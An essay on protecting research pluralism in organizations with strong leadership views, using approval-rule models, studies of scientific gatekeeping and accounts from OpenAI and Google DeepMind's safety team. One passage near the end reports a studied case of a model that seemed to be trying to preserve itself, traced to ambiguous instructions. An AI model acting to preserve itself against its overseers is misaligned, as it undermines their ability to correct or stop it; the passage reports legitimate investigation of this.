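# Practices that keep research pluralism alive under strong leadership views

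## What internal research pluralism is and how leaders' convictions narrow it

An organization practises research pluralism when it commits people and resources to several approaches that rest on different assumptions. Each approach is usually a research agenda, which is a set of connected projects based on a shared view of a problem and how to solve it. Two agendas add to pluralism only if they could fail for different reasons, so ten teams that all depend on one assumption count as one approach.

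The question is somewhat urgent in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because its researchers disagree about which methods will work. Some favour interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Others expect more from better training or from monitoring what models do. Nearly all of them need compute, the processing capacity to train, run and study AI models, and an organization's leaders decide who gets it. The leadership view is these leaders' judgement about which agendas are promising. Drug companies and universities face the same difficulty, and most of the measured evidence comes from them.

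An organization can have pluralism of opinion, where people may dissent in meetings or in writing without suffering for it, and still have very little pluralism of work, where dissenting ideas get staff and compute. An objection in a meeting produces no data, so nobody learns whether the objector was right unless somebody spends months on the alternative. Letting people argue takes few resources, and a leader who enjoys argument may sincerely believe that the organization is open to other approaches even when nobody is working on them.

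### Four points at which a project can end

Suppose the leaders of an alignment lab believe in interpretability, but one of their researchers thinks it will mature too late and wants to build tools that monitor models from the outside. Her project can end at any of four points.

A line of research can end before anyone proposes it. A researcher may never write up an idea because she expects a refusal, or expects the idea to make her look as if she misunderstands the organization's purpose. The idea then never appears on the list of rejected projects, and a leader who reads that list may conclude that nobody wanted to do anything else.

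If she does write it up, someone has to approve it, and that person will probably ask for a theory of change, an account of how the project's results would lead to the outcome it is meant to serve. Hers depends on interpretability arriving late, which is exactly what the leaders doubt, so the project looks weak for the same reason that it would be informative. If a project is approved and fails, everyone can see the mistake, which is called a false acceptance. Refusing a project that would have succeeded is a false rejection, and it normally stays invisible because nobody ran the project. Leaders therefore regret false acceptances much more often.

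The next hazard is that a researcher gets permission to proceed but no engineer, budget or place in the queue for compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that each branch of the research organization ties about three to five bets into the main roadmap, and that dividing up compute is one of the times when leaders have to ask whether people and machines are going to the highest priorities. The question is sensible, but it can leave a low-priority project without resources even though no one has refused it.

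Finally, leaders decide whether a project continues. Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a manager must sometimes ask a person to give up a project they really care about and hand it to someone else. Managers everywhere do this, often for good reasons, but a project outside the main agenda is more exposed to it because its early results are compared with the mature results of an approach that has had years of staff and tooling.

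The devices that organizations use to keep other approaches alive differ mainly in which of these points they guard.

| Point | How a leadership view can end the project | Devices that guard this point |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The researcher expects a refusal and says nothing | Bottom-up proposals, which the researcher who wants to do the work starts without a manager's assignment |
| Approval | The person deciding relies on the assumptions that the project disputes | Several people with the power to approve; researcher-led teams that choose their own projects |
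| Resources | The project has permission but no staff, money or compute | Exploratory budgets, which leaders reserve for work outside the main agendas |
| Continuation | Leaders stop the project, or move its people, before it can show a result | Long funding terms; strategy reviews, which are scheduled decisions to continue, change, expand or stop an agenda |

Internal red teams fit the table less neatly because they don't protect any particular project. Their job is to find flaws in their own organization's plans or methods. They challenge the leadership view itself, so any help they give comes at approval and continuation, when leaders weigh the main plan against its rivals. Strategy reviews can do something similar if they cover the favoured agendas too. If leaders review only the projects they doubt, regular reviews just give them more chances to stop one.

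A practice that protects pluralism at one stage does not protect it at the others. An exploratory budget does not help a researcher who never proposes anything, and a generous proposal scheme accomplishes little if the winners then wait a year for compute.

### Influence without a veto

Leaders also exert much of their influence without making any decision, through persuasion, deference from others and the choice of colleagues.

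Persuasion is the least objectionable of these, and often it's how people learn. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave an example in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He believed language models would need some new way of reasoning and that finding it would take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed about the need but thought the problem might not be so hard, and Brown came to think Sutskever had been right. Nothing went wrong in that case. But when one respected person persuades twenty others, the organization has little more evidence for the view than it had before, even though many more people now hold it.

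Deference can narrow research with even less argument. Chen describes OpenAI's research as a meritocracy in which the managers are often the people who did the best research earlier. When such a manager is convinced of a path, he says, people weigh that heavily. This is reasonable for each researcher, because the manager's record is informative. But when everyone defers to the same few managers, everyone repeats those managers' mistakes. Chen also says, however, that researchers have brought hard evidence against the prevailing view, and that many ideas nobody at the top was steering have become core parts of the roadmap.

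Leaders' convictions can also narrow research through hiring and promotion. Chen said that promising researchers are hard to spot before they join, and that experienced managers develop a feel for who is promising, including a "gut check" on whether the person's intuitions match their own. He added that researchers differ, and that some valuable ones arrive with projects that seem almost too crazy and win people over to another way of seeing things. Even so, a manager who promotes people with matching intuitions will end up surrounded by people who agree, without having rejected any proposals. Practices that protect disfavoured work only help if someone on the staff wants to do it, and hiring can screen that person out years earlier.

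In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) measured a similar effect in academic biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and studied what happened next in the narrow subfields where each had worked. An algorithm defined the subfields by grouping articles according to their titles, abstracts and keywords, not by citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on the journal and year of a central article, its number of authors, its citations and the eminent scientist's age.

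The comparison is a difference-in-differences: the change in the bereaved subfields after the death, minus the change in the matched subfields over the same years. In simplified form the model is

E[articles per year] = exp(β₁·After + β₂·After × Bereaved + controls),

where the controls absorb the calendar year, the age of the subfield and whatever is permanently peculiar to it. The coefficient β₂ carries the effect of the death, and 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) turns it into a percentage.

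After the star died, scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6 percent more articles, while the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer. These changes roughly offset each other, and total activity rose by 5 percent, an imprecise estimate. The newcomers' extra work was also unusually good, as measured by citations. The number of their articles in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of these scientists had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star lived. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on literature from outside it.

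The stars' formal power explains very little of what had kept outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The effect was concentrated among the most eminent. Outsiders' output rose by about 13 percent after the death of a star whose citations were above the median, but by a statistically insignificant 4 percent when the star's citations were below it. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a luminary was itself the deterrent. They also found signs of indirect control, with outsiders entering less where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, wrote many journal editorials or held much of the subfield's funding. Those patterns are correlations, and several are statistically weak.

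This is good evidence that a dominant figure can narrow a field without refusing anybody anything, which is the failure at the proposal point. It is less direct evidence about a single organization. The outsiders in the study had their own laboratories and salaries elsewhere, whereas a researcher inside a company depends on the leader for both, so the deterrent may be stronger there, though this is a guess. Azoulay and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings apply to industrial research, where market signals help to choose the approach, and they expect insiders to keep control where research needs expensive, specialized equipment. Frontier AI research has both features. The study also did not test any practice for protecting pluralism. It examined the effects of a death, which removes a person's reputation, judgement and patronage all at once, and no budget rule has that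 effect.

They are also cautious about drawing conclusions about welfare. The newcomers moved their effort from other subjects and published no more in total than before. Gatekeeping may help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions, and the prospect of shaping a field may help draw scientists into risky work.

### The case for conviction

OpenAI's reasoning models are the best-documented case in AI of a leadership view that widened the range of work. OpenAI trains these language models to work through a problem at length before answering, by rewarding successful attempts. It released the first, o1, in September 2024. McGrew dates serious development of the idea to 2021. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the first results that gave the researchers confidence came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. OpenAI had therefore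 pursued the idea for about two years largely on the belief that it would work.

It had to compete with OpenAI's existing recipe, training a model on a vast body of text and then refining it, which was producing better models each year. Chen remembers colleagues asking, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to push on, and says that it took a lot of steering to bring the whole company behind the bet. He doesn't say how many people doubted it, but other accounts confirm that some of the project's own team did. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after the release, Brown said that much of the earlier research had not panned out and that the leadership kept investing anyway. Lightman said that he had started with less conviction than Brown, and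 Akkaya said that the path had not been obvious to her for a long time. Brown also recalled a colleague who left for a competitor before the announcement because he thought OpenAI was making too much of the new models. The competitor then shifted its whole research agenda towards models of this kind.

A rule that supported each approach in proportion to its popularity might well have ended this one. Leaders can protect a minority project more quickly and with less effort than any committee can, and an objection to strong leadership views that ignores this is misdirected.

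This story is limited evidence because all of these people worked on the approach that won and spoke after it had won. People seldom make podcasts about convictions that came to nothing. Akkaya did describe a setback in her own work at OpenAI, where she had joined the robotics team because she and her colleagues thought robots were the way to general AI, but the work hit roadblocks. The case shows that a leader's conviction can add an approach, but not how often this happens.

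It also conflates two things that leaders did. They added to pluralism by keeping a doubtful project alive through two lean years, but they later concentrated the company's research by getting everyone behind it. That was perhaps fully justified by then, but it made reasoning part of the main line that the next unpopular idea would have to compete with. Lightman changed his mind when the new general method outscored all the specialized mathematics systems he had spent most of his time at OpenAI building. He also saw the model detect its own mistakes and backtrack, which he had not expected from a language model. He could compare the two approaches because OpenAI had funded both.

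### What would count as a device working

At a minimum, a practice meant to protect pluralism should ensure that work the leaders would not have chosen still has staff and compute after a year or two. Survival alone could mean that the organization keeps a few harmless projects for show. A better sign is that some of these projects change the main plan, by joining it or by stopping part of it. The ultimate aim is better results, but these are the hardest to establish because that requires a comparison with what the same organization would have done without the practice. Alignment also has no agreed measure of results, whereas drug companies can at least count the medicines that reach patients.

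The evidence on these matters varies in strength. An organization's own description of its practices is the weakest, since the people giving it have reasons to make the place sound open, and they often describe a rule without saying how many people used it. Chen's remark about bottom-up ideas is evidence of this kind. Testimony from former staff and case studies by outsiders are somewhat better, though former staff have their own motives and writers tend to pick striking cases. Statistical comparisons between organizations or funding schemes add numbers, but the groups may have differed from the start. Natural experiments, such as the deaths that Azoulay and colleagues used, reduce that worry because something outside the researchers' control made the difference. Controlled experiments reduce it most, because chance decides who gets the practice being tested.

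The ranking is based on how well a piece of evidence separates cause from coincidence, which often doesn't match how relevant it is. Even a flawless experiment on students who argue over a business case for an hour may reveal little about how a laboratory divides its compute for the year. A frank account from inside that laboratory may be highly relevant but prove almost nothing. AI safety groups have mostly published insider accounts of this kind.

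## Bottom-up project proposals and who can approve them

Many organizations let anyone on the staff propose a project. When an employer asks for ideas, people have less reason to keep disfavoured ones to themselves, which is the first point where such a project can end. But if only one person, or a group of people who think alike, can approve proposals, the organization will fund roughly what it would have funded anyway. Markus Reitzig analysed more than 10,000 proposals from the staff of one multinational. He writes in *Is Your Company Choosing the Best Innovation Ideas?* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that large organizations usually have enough ideas and that their real trouble is finding the good ones.

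An open invitation can also do harm. *The Role of Senior Management in Opportunity Formation* argues that when senior managers only react to staff proposals, many projects are too costly or don't fit the firm's strategy, and the refusals discourage the people who developed them. A researcher who wants to build monitoring tools at a lab that believes in interpretability may switch to proposing interpretability projects after only two refusals. Her managers would then see what looks like a healthy flow of bottom-up proposals, even though all of them would fall within the main agenda.

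### One yes or two

The standard model of approval rules comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986). In their model, the people who screen projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. How an organization arranges its screeners affects which mistake it makes more often. In a hierarchy, every screener must approve a project, so one that passes the first screener can still fail with the second. In a polyarchy, a single approval is enough, so a project that one screener rejects can go to another.

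Suppose two screeners each accept a certain kind of project with probability p, and their decisions are statistically independent. A hierarchy requires both to accept the project, so it approves it with probability p². A polyarchy rejects the project only if both refuse it, so it approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

For example, let each screener accept good projects with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.3. The hierarchy approves 49 percent of the good projects and 9 percent of the bad. The polyarchy approves 91 percent of the good ones, but also 51 percent of the bad. Which of these is better depends on how common good projects are and how much a failure costs. If 20 percent of proposals are good and worth 10 each, and a bad project loses c, then

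expected value per proposal = 0.2 × 10 × (share of good projects approved) − 0.8 × c × (share of bad projects approved).

| Approval rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Value if a bad project costs 1 | Value if a bad project costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy: both screeners must say yes | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| One screener decides alone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 0.20 |
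| Polyarchy: either screener's yes suffices | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.41 | −0.22 |

The polyarchy is worth 50% more than the hierarchy when failures are cheap, but it loses money when they are expensive. With these numbers, the ranking reverses when a failure costs 2.5, where all three rules are worth 0.80. An organization that funded every proposal without reading any would also break even at that cost. This match depends on the two error rates being equal, but even when they differ, fewer people should have to approve a proposal if failures cost less.

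Most research organizations run both small projects, such as a prototype that takes one person six weeks, and big ones, such as a large training run or a newly hired team. Much less is lost when a small project fails, so a lab that sends both through the same chain of approvals is probably too strict with the small ones.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project when enough members favour it, and weighed the gains from more evaluation against the resources it uses. In the example, a committee of three that needs two votes approves 78 percent of good projects and 22 percent of bad ones. The committee is worth 1.40 per proposal when failures do little harm, almost as much as the polyarchy, and 0.70 when they do a lot of harm, which is better than the hierarchy, but it takes a third person's time. *The robustness of optimal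 organizational architectures* reaches a compatible result, that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually not the best available designs.

So for an average proposal, few arrangements do better than a small committee. But pluralism depends on proposals that most of the committee has a particular reason to doubt. Suppose two of the three members share the leaders' faith in interpretability and would each accept the monitoring project with probability 0.1, while the third doesn't share it and would accept with probability 0.7. If one yes is enough, the project has a 76 percent chance of approval. If it needs a majority, the chance is 14 percent, and if it needs all three, less than 1 percent. An organization can therefore put a dissenter on the committee, adopt a sensible voting rule, and still refuse most of what the majority doubts.

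### When several approvers amount to one

The calculations so far assume that screeners make up their own minds. If they all defer to the leader, every verdict is the leader's verdict. Both p² and 1 − (1 − p)² then collapse to p, and the polyarchy's value in the cheap case falls from 1.41 to 1.16, the value of a single screener. Partial deference has a partial effect. If r is the correlation between two screeners' verdicts on projects of the same quality, the polyarchy approves with probability

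1 − (1 − p)² − r·p(1 − p).

At r = 0.5 it is worth about 1.29, halfway between the two. Deference also lowers the hierarchy's value in the expensive case from 0.62 to 0.20, because the second signer no longer catches the first signer's mistakes. Leaders who care mainly about avoiding expensive failures should want independent approvers too.

People can defer without being ordered to. Mark Chen has remarked that people at OpenAI weigh a respected manager's conviction heavily. Discussion among approvers can also lead to deference. Roberto (2022), in *Negativity Bias*, recounts research by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues on the review of scientific proposals. Negative information had more power than positive, so expert evaluators who shared their views could become more conservative about what to fund. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Better Ways to Green-Light New Projects* adds that one panel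 member often introduces an application to the rest, and that this person's framing can create an artificial consensus. An easy way to reduce both problems is to have people record a verdict before they talk.

Agreement among approvers is much harder to fix when it comes from shared beliefs. Even if they judge honestly and never consult one another, approvers who all think monitoring will become unnecessary will all refuse the monitoring project. Adding more people who share their beliefs achieves little. An organization can check its records to see how often its approvers disagree about a proposal. If they almost never do, a rule that lets any one of them approve a proposal changes very little.

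### How a supervisor changes what people propose and choose

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, screeners judge the same way whatever structure they work in. Real people react to the structure, and Keum and See (2017) tested how in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*. They define hierarchy as managerial oversight, the extent to which people need a supervisor's presence and approval to do their work. Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy is a chain of vetoes, so Keum and See's results don't test that model.

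The 101 participants were adults recruited online and told to imagine being junior managers. They were randomly assigned to teams, 47 to one led by a vice president who would monitor progress and assess their output, and 54 to a team of equals who would evaluate the output themselves. Everyone first listed ideas for protecting the environment, then picked the best five from a list that mixed their own ideas with 20 others, supposedly from co-workers.

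People under the vice president produced 6.68 ideas on average, compared with 7.80 in the flat teams. Outside raters found no significant difference in the quality of the ideas. However, oversight helped people choose among them. In the flat teams, a participant's own ideas made up about 28 percent of the list but 48.9 percent of their picks. Under the vice president, people were less attached to their own ideas, which made up 37.4 percent of their picks. The raters also judged the picks made under the vice president slightly more original, though no more feasible.

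The task usually took less than half an hour and paid $1.50, and some of the results are fragile. The difference in the number of ideas is significant at the usual level only with a one-sided test and after adjusting for the time people spent. More importantly for pluralism, the vice president was fictional and had no known opinion about which ideas were good. The experiment therefore tests the effect of being watched, but it can't show what happens when the person watching is known to favour some ideas, as at a lab with strong leadership views. People there might pick whatever they expect the boss to like.

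Keum and See also studied sales records for about 199,000 designs across 16 brands at a fashion retailer, and asked 13 designers how much oversight each brand imposed. Success depends mostly on inventing designs for trendy clothes planned months ahead, and mostly on choosing well among past designs for basics. Each extra point of oversight on a five-point scale was associated with selling 3.1 percentage points more of the stock for basics, but 0.9 percentage points less for trendy clothes planned ahead. When brands planned trendy clothes during the season, so that designers could choose among trends already visible in the shops, each extra point of oversight was associated with selling 9.7 percentage points more.

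In the trendy lines planned ahead, brands with more oversight had fewer designs that sold under half their stock, but also fewer that sold over 85 percent. Giving up big successes to avoid failures is a bad trade for research if one breakthrough makes up for many failures. However, the comparison is only a correlation between brands, and a clothing company learns within a season whether a design succeeded, whereas it may take years to learn whether an alignment project did.

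Together, the two studies suggest keeping supervisors out of proposal writing but retaining oversight of which proposals are chosen. Keum and See cite the design firm IDEO, where staff put forward ideas on unsigned notes and a senior consultant later moderates the discussion and vote. In a research lab, the natural moderator would be someone with no stake in the main agenda.

### Whose ideas get through

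Approvers may also favour proposals from their own part of the organization. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom-up strategy formulation*, analysed innovation proposals inside a large consumer goods company. Evaluators favoured ideas from people in their own division and facility, and the bias was greatest in small or high-status units. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within*, the data covered some 10,000 ideas that employees submitted between 2006 and 2008. Middle managers rated about 42 percent of the ideas favourably, but rated those from their own units almost 16 percent above the baseline. If the baseline is that overall rate, ideas from a manager's own unit had about a 49 percent chance of a favourable rating.

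A later experiment, described in the Strategic Management Society's *Blinding idea evaluation*, tested for such biases by hiding who had proposed each idea. It found little sign of them, including against people from other units and locations, which casts doubt on how general the earlier result is. Both results could be right, since companies differ and the later study used a different method. Either way, hiding names would do little to help a researcher with an unpopular approach, because the proposal itself shows what she disagrees with.

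Sorenson proposes making use of the bias. Managers would evaluate only proposals from their own units, then argue in later rounds for the ones they liked. Each idea would be judged first by someone inclined to favour it. This should help a unit whose outlook differs from the leadership's, but not someone whose own manager is sceptical.

### How panels treat unfamiliar projects

In *Evaluating Novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017) studied an engineering consultancy with several thousand engineers in more than 40 countries, where any employee could propose a research project. Unusually, they could see the projects the firm refused as well as those it funded. Between 2006 and 2008 employees submitted 556 proposals. Eight panels, each with its own budget, funded 244 in full and 186 in part, and rejected 126. The projects were small, with an average award of under $25,000 in 2008.

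Each panel had a chair and at least three other members, who were senior managers or engineers with a record of technical excellence. A proposal went to only one of the eight panels, and applicants learned which one after submitting. The panels relied on comments from a few outsiders. One member, an electrical engineer, reported being "very influenced by who's commented on it" when a proposal was in a less familiar field. Several members' votes can therefore depend on a single expert's comment.

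To measure novelty, Criscuolo and colleagues took 574 keywords from the expertise profiles that 3,131 employees had written. For each proposal they calculated what share of its possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in those profiles. A proposal to study how the colour temperature of lamps affects productivity and absenteeism is the kind that scores high. They then estimated the share of requested money that a proposal received, using a model that, apart from its many control variables, has the form

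funding = 2.21·N − 4.31·N²,

where N is novelty. The curve rises, peaks at N = 2.21 ÷ (2 × 4.31), or about 0.26, and then falls. Panels were most generous to projects in which about a quarter of the keyword pairs were new to the firm, and 39 percent of the proposals were beyond that point. The fall at the high end is statistically firmer than the rise at the low end.

The interviews suggest why. One person who had helped allocate the money asked, "Why research something that we'll never actually be able to implement?" The question is reasonable for an engineering firm, but it makes what the firm learns about next depend on its present business. Criscuolo and colleagues also point out that very novel projects take more effort to evaluate and can threaten managers' territory.

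The level of novelty that panels favoured most was lower when they had more text to read. They considered 44 proposals at a time on average, and as many as 118. Panels whose members had more varied expertise favoured more novelty. Applicants who worked in the same place as a panel member had an advantage with conventional proposals, but it shrank as novelty rose. Criscuolo and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that panel members may fear accusations of favouritism or may see local colleagues as rivals for money. This is a problem for Sorenson's remedy, which depends on nearby managers being good advocates.

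Novel proposals also did worse later in the meeting, in the one panel for which the researchers knew the order of business. Bocconi University's *Why firms smash innovative research and development projects* describes a follow-up study of 763 decisions by one of the eight panels. The team reports in its article for MIT Sloan Management Review that funding one project made the panel less likely to fund the next, even when the order was random. Differences in the quality of the proposals therefore can't explain the effect.

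But Criscuolo and colleagues did not observe how the projects turned out, so the panels may have been right about the strangest ones. Their measure of novelty also doesn't capture disagreement with leaders, since a proposal can combine entirely familiar words and still contradict the organization's plan. Similarly, varied expertise doesn't guarantee varied views. A physicist, a neuroscientist and a software engineer on the same panel could all believe in interpretability. The study supports using smaller agendas and more varied panels to get unfamiliar work funded, but it is weaker support for the claim that such panels would fund dissent.

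### Better routes to a yes

None of these studies took place in an AI lab, and groups in those labs, such as Google DeepMind's safety teams, have their own rules about who may approve a project. Still, the model and the studies suggest some fairly specific choices.

An organization should let several people each approve a small project alone, and choose people who disagree about what will work. Each should control some money or staff time, because approval means little without resources. When nobody inside is independent enough, outsiders can help. Criscuolo recommends them and cites the drug company GSK, which brought in external experts to judge the plans of its competing research units.

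An organization can afford to approve proposals this generously if the first stage is cheap. The consultancy's panels sometimes paid only for a scoping study, a small investigation of whether a larger project makes sense. In the expensive case from earlier, the polyarchy lost 0.22 per proposal. If either screener can instead approve a scoping study costing 0.5, and a manager who sees the results then continues 90 percent of the good projects and 10 percent of the bad ones, the scheme is worth 1.14 per proposal. Requiring both screeners to approve the study would reduce that to 0.76, because many good projects would be rejected before they could show results.

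This works only if the study is informative. If the manager learns nothing from it and continues 70 percent of the good projects and 30 percent of the bad, the value of the open scheme falls to 0.37, which is less than the value of the plain hierarchy with no study. Some alignment ideas will have this problem. Six weeks is enough to discover that a monitoring tool misses obvious misbehaviour, but perhaps not whether it would catch a much more capable model. And if the leader alone decides which studies continue, the leader can still refuse the same projects, only later.

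Letting researchers take a refused proposal to a second approver creates a polyarchy in sequence, which saves effort because the second approver sees only what the first turned down. At the consultancy, some applications went to more than one panel. The second approver should have a separate budget and preferably decide before reading the first one's reasons, given how strongly negative information influences reviewers. The applicant should see those reasons, though. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a system at the telecoms company Ericsson in which moderators explain each decision within a month, and the whole organization can read the explanation. Written reasons help people tell whether a proposal was refused for its quality or because of the approver's assumptions. A researcher can fix a flawed method, but if the approver objects that interpretability will make her project unnecessary,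 she needs to take the proposal to someone else.

The same article describes several ways to approve projects without an expert panel. BMW gave shop-floor workers a limited number of blue buttons to allocate among proposals, and Siemens used a prediction market, in which employees trade on their forecasts of which ideas will succeed. The results sometimes contradict the executives' judgment. But these methods favor popular projects, and in a lab that hires people with similar intuitions, the popular choice is likely to be the main agenda. OpenAI's reasoning project, which some of its own team doubted at first, might not have won approval this way.

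Lotteries avoid that problem. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among all proposals that met basic requirements, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when reviewers can't agree how to rank projects. According to the article, early research suggests that lotteries produce science at least as good as formal selection does. Both funders are public and have many applicants, and a company may find it strange to choose its work by chance. But a lab could reasonably draw lots for two or three small projects a year from the proposals on which its approvers disagree. A leader could then influence which proposals enter the draw but not which ones win.

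### The price of saying yes more often

More approvals mean more weak projects. If the example lab receives 100 proposals, the hierarchy approves 17 of them, a single screener 38 and the polyarchy 59. About 41 of those 59 are bad. Even when failures use few enough resources to make this worthwhile, the staff will be aware that they spend much of their time on things that don't work.

Evaluation also takes time. In the example, the polyarchy needs 1.6 readings per proposal and the hierarchy needs 1.4, and the readers are often senior researchers with their own projects.

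Thin staffing is probably the more serious problem. If the lab has 60 researchers, the hierarchy's 17 projects can have three or four people each, while the polyarchy's 59 get one each. A project that needs an engineer and a theorist may fail with one person, and its failure will look like evidence against the idea. Part-funding carries the same risk. It suits a scoping study, but a panel can also use it to avoid an argument by giving a project enough to start but too little to finish. If a lab approves 59 projects but can properly staff only 20, it in effect turns down the other 39 later and less openly, by leaving them waiting for people and compute.

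## Researcher-led teams at Google DeepMind and other safety organizations

When a lab approves more projects than it can staff, many of them have to wait. One remedy is to make researchers recruit colleagues before a project starts. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, works roughly this way. The team looks for technical ways to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, from doing severe harm.

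Most of the evidence on how this team and similar ones choose their work comes from their own hiring posts, summaries and interviews. Insiders may describe their teams too favorably, especially since many of these writers wanted to attract applicants.

### How projects started in early 2025

Rohin Shah, who leads the team, explained how its members choose projects in a hiring post for Google DeepMind in early 2025. Managers generally did not assign people to topics. A member could choose a project if she convinced Shah that it had a decent theory of change and found enough collaborators to move it forward at a reasonable pace. Managers assigned tasks somewhat more often in Frontier Safety, the part of the team that develops and carries out Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework is a policy on what precautions to take when a model has particular dangerous capabilities. A company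 that has published such a policy needs all the resulting work done, including work nobody would choose.

"Decent" is a fairly low standard. A leader who prefers interpretability can agree that a monitoring project might help, even if they would turn it down when choosing between the two. The standard helps researchers less when their project depends on an assumption the leader thinks is plainly false.

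The need for collaborators gives colleagues some power, but they can't get a project approved if Shah finds it unconvincing. A project needs both Shah's agreement and theirs, so the rule resembles Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy more than their polyarchy.

Colleagues' time was also the team's scarcest resource. Shah wrote that compute held back none of its current projects, and he guessed that 10 percent more people would have about ten times the impact of 10 percent more compute. In effect, members allocated that scarce time among themselves by deciding whose project to join.

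This can be hard on unpopular ideas. Suppose a project needs two collaborators, and 30 colleagues decide independently whether to join. If each would join with probability 0.1, the chance of finding at least two is

1 − 0.9³⁰ − 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.82.

If each would join with probability 0.02, the project has only about a 0.12 chance of starting. That makes it almost seven times less likely to start, though interest has fallen only to a fifth. Nobody has refused the project, so the researcher may conclude that she failed to make a good case for it.

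### What a "made up" 50 percent implies

Shah wrote that the team had no clean way of setting priorities, because its priorities implicitly combined the views of many members. He estimated that his own views drove roughly 50 percent of overall prioritization, though he called this "a completely made up number." He attributed his influence to formal authority, persuasion and other people's deference.

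Many people on the team originated projects, but each project needed Shah's approval, so the projects can't be divided into half that he chose and half that the members chose. A member might start a project because Shah had persuaded her of its premise, and even a project that owed nothing to his views had to have a theory of change he found decent.

Having many people originate ideas is valuable because they can pursue ones that Shah didn't think of, even from fields he doesn't know. But if he misjudges which assumptions are credible, the mistake affects everyone's proposals.

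A rough way to see how concentrated such influence is uses the effective number of decision-makers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of influence. If Shah has half the influence and 25 colleagues have 2 percent each, the effective number is

1 ÷ (0.5² + 25 × 0.02²) = 1 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 3.8.

If Shah had half the say over priorities, a team of 26 would set them about as narrowly as four people with an equal say. Hiring more people would barely change this, since the equivalent number of people can't exceed four while one person holds half. If his share fell to 30 percent, that number would rise to about nine. These estimates rest on an invented figure and treat Shah's views as his own, though he has presumably taken many of them from colleagues.

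In the same post, Shah listed six things he hoped the team would accomplish by the end of 2025, such as publishing a roadmap for AGI safety, and guessed that it would manage four or five. Since the members chose their own work, his forecast suggests that he had a fair idea of what they would choose. Many of the projects were probably already under way.

Shah also preferred "roofshots", simple or obvious work that mostly needs foresight and good execution, to "moonshots", which aim for a breakthrough. He expected a steady series of roofshots to achieve more than a moonshot would, and sooner. He may well be right, but someone with a strange idea and a small chance of a large success would have to pitch it to a person who doubts that research usually advances that way. Shah also wrote that he liked his team's work better than other labs', but acknowledged that "of course I would say that", given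 his influence over it.

### Sending ideas outside

Shah used to think that the team should work on whatever seemed most important. By early 2025 he wanted its research to meet at least one of two tests: either Google DeepMind would clearly need to use the results in its own practice at some point, or the work used an advantage of being inside a leading lab, such as large amounts of compute, access to the internals of the best models or confidential knowledge. He still had confidence in the team's other work. He thought, for example, that the team had the best explanation of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorized its training examples. But he thought that enough important work met the tests, and work that met neither didn't look massively more important.

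When a member wanted to do important work that met neither test, Shah was more likely to suggest collaborating with outsiders or mentoring through MATS, a programme that pairs newer alignment researchers with experienced ones. Around 10 members did substantial external mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 researchers and produced about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, later counted more than 70 pieces of externally advised work over two years.

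Mentoring is an efficient way to get ideas tested, since ten people giving part of their time could hardly have produced 25 more papers on their own. The mentors also see the results first and can bring them back to the team. Mentored projects can also extend the team's own work. For example, the team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. It then supervised outside work to develop such investigations into a field.

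Outside research can change minds at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most useful external work so far was probably Redwood Research's on AI control, which is about preventing harm from a model even if it is misaligned. The team had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's distinction between trusted and untrusted models influenced how Shah thought about evaluating the monitoring. Redwood started that work itself, so the example shows that the lab can learn from outsiders, but not that ideas return after the lab has sent them away.

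Exporting an idea to outsiders mostly preserves pluralism in the field rather than inside the organization, where the idea gets a few of the mentor's hours but no engineers and no place in the plan. If the idea fails, it may be hard to tell whether it was wrong or the outsiders lacked access to good enough models. The two tests also sort projects by where people can best do them, rather than by whether they challenge what the team believes. For example, a researcher who wants to build monitoring tools from records of how a company's own staff use its AI agents cannot hand that project to students, even if her leaders dislike it.

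### From free choice towards a shared plan

In July 2026 Google DeepMind published another hiring post for the team. The post said the team's thinking about research had mostly not changed since the 2025 post, but it described a more unified team, whose work was meant to feed into "one overarching approach (which consists of many different bets)". It gave this aim as a major reason for writing long technical roadmaps, which Shah and Farquhar found very useful for organizing work internally.

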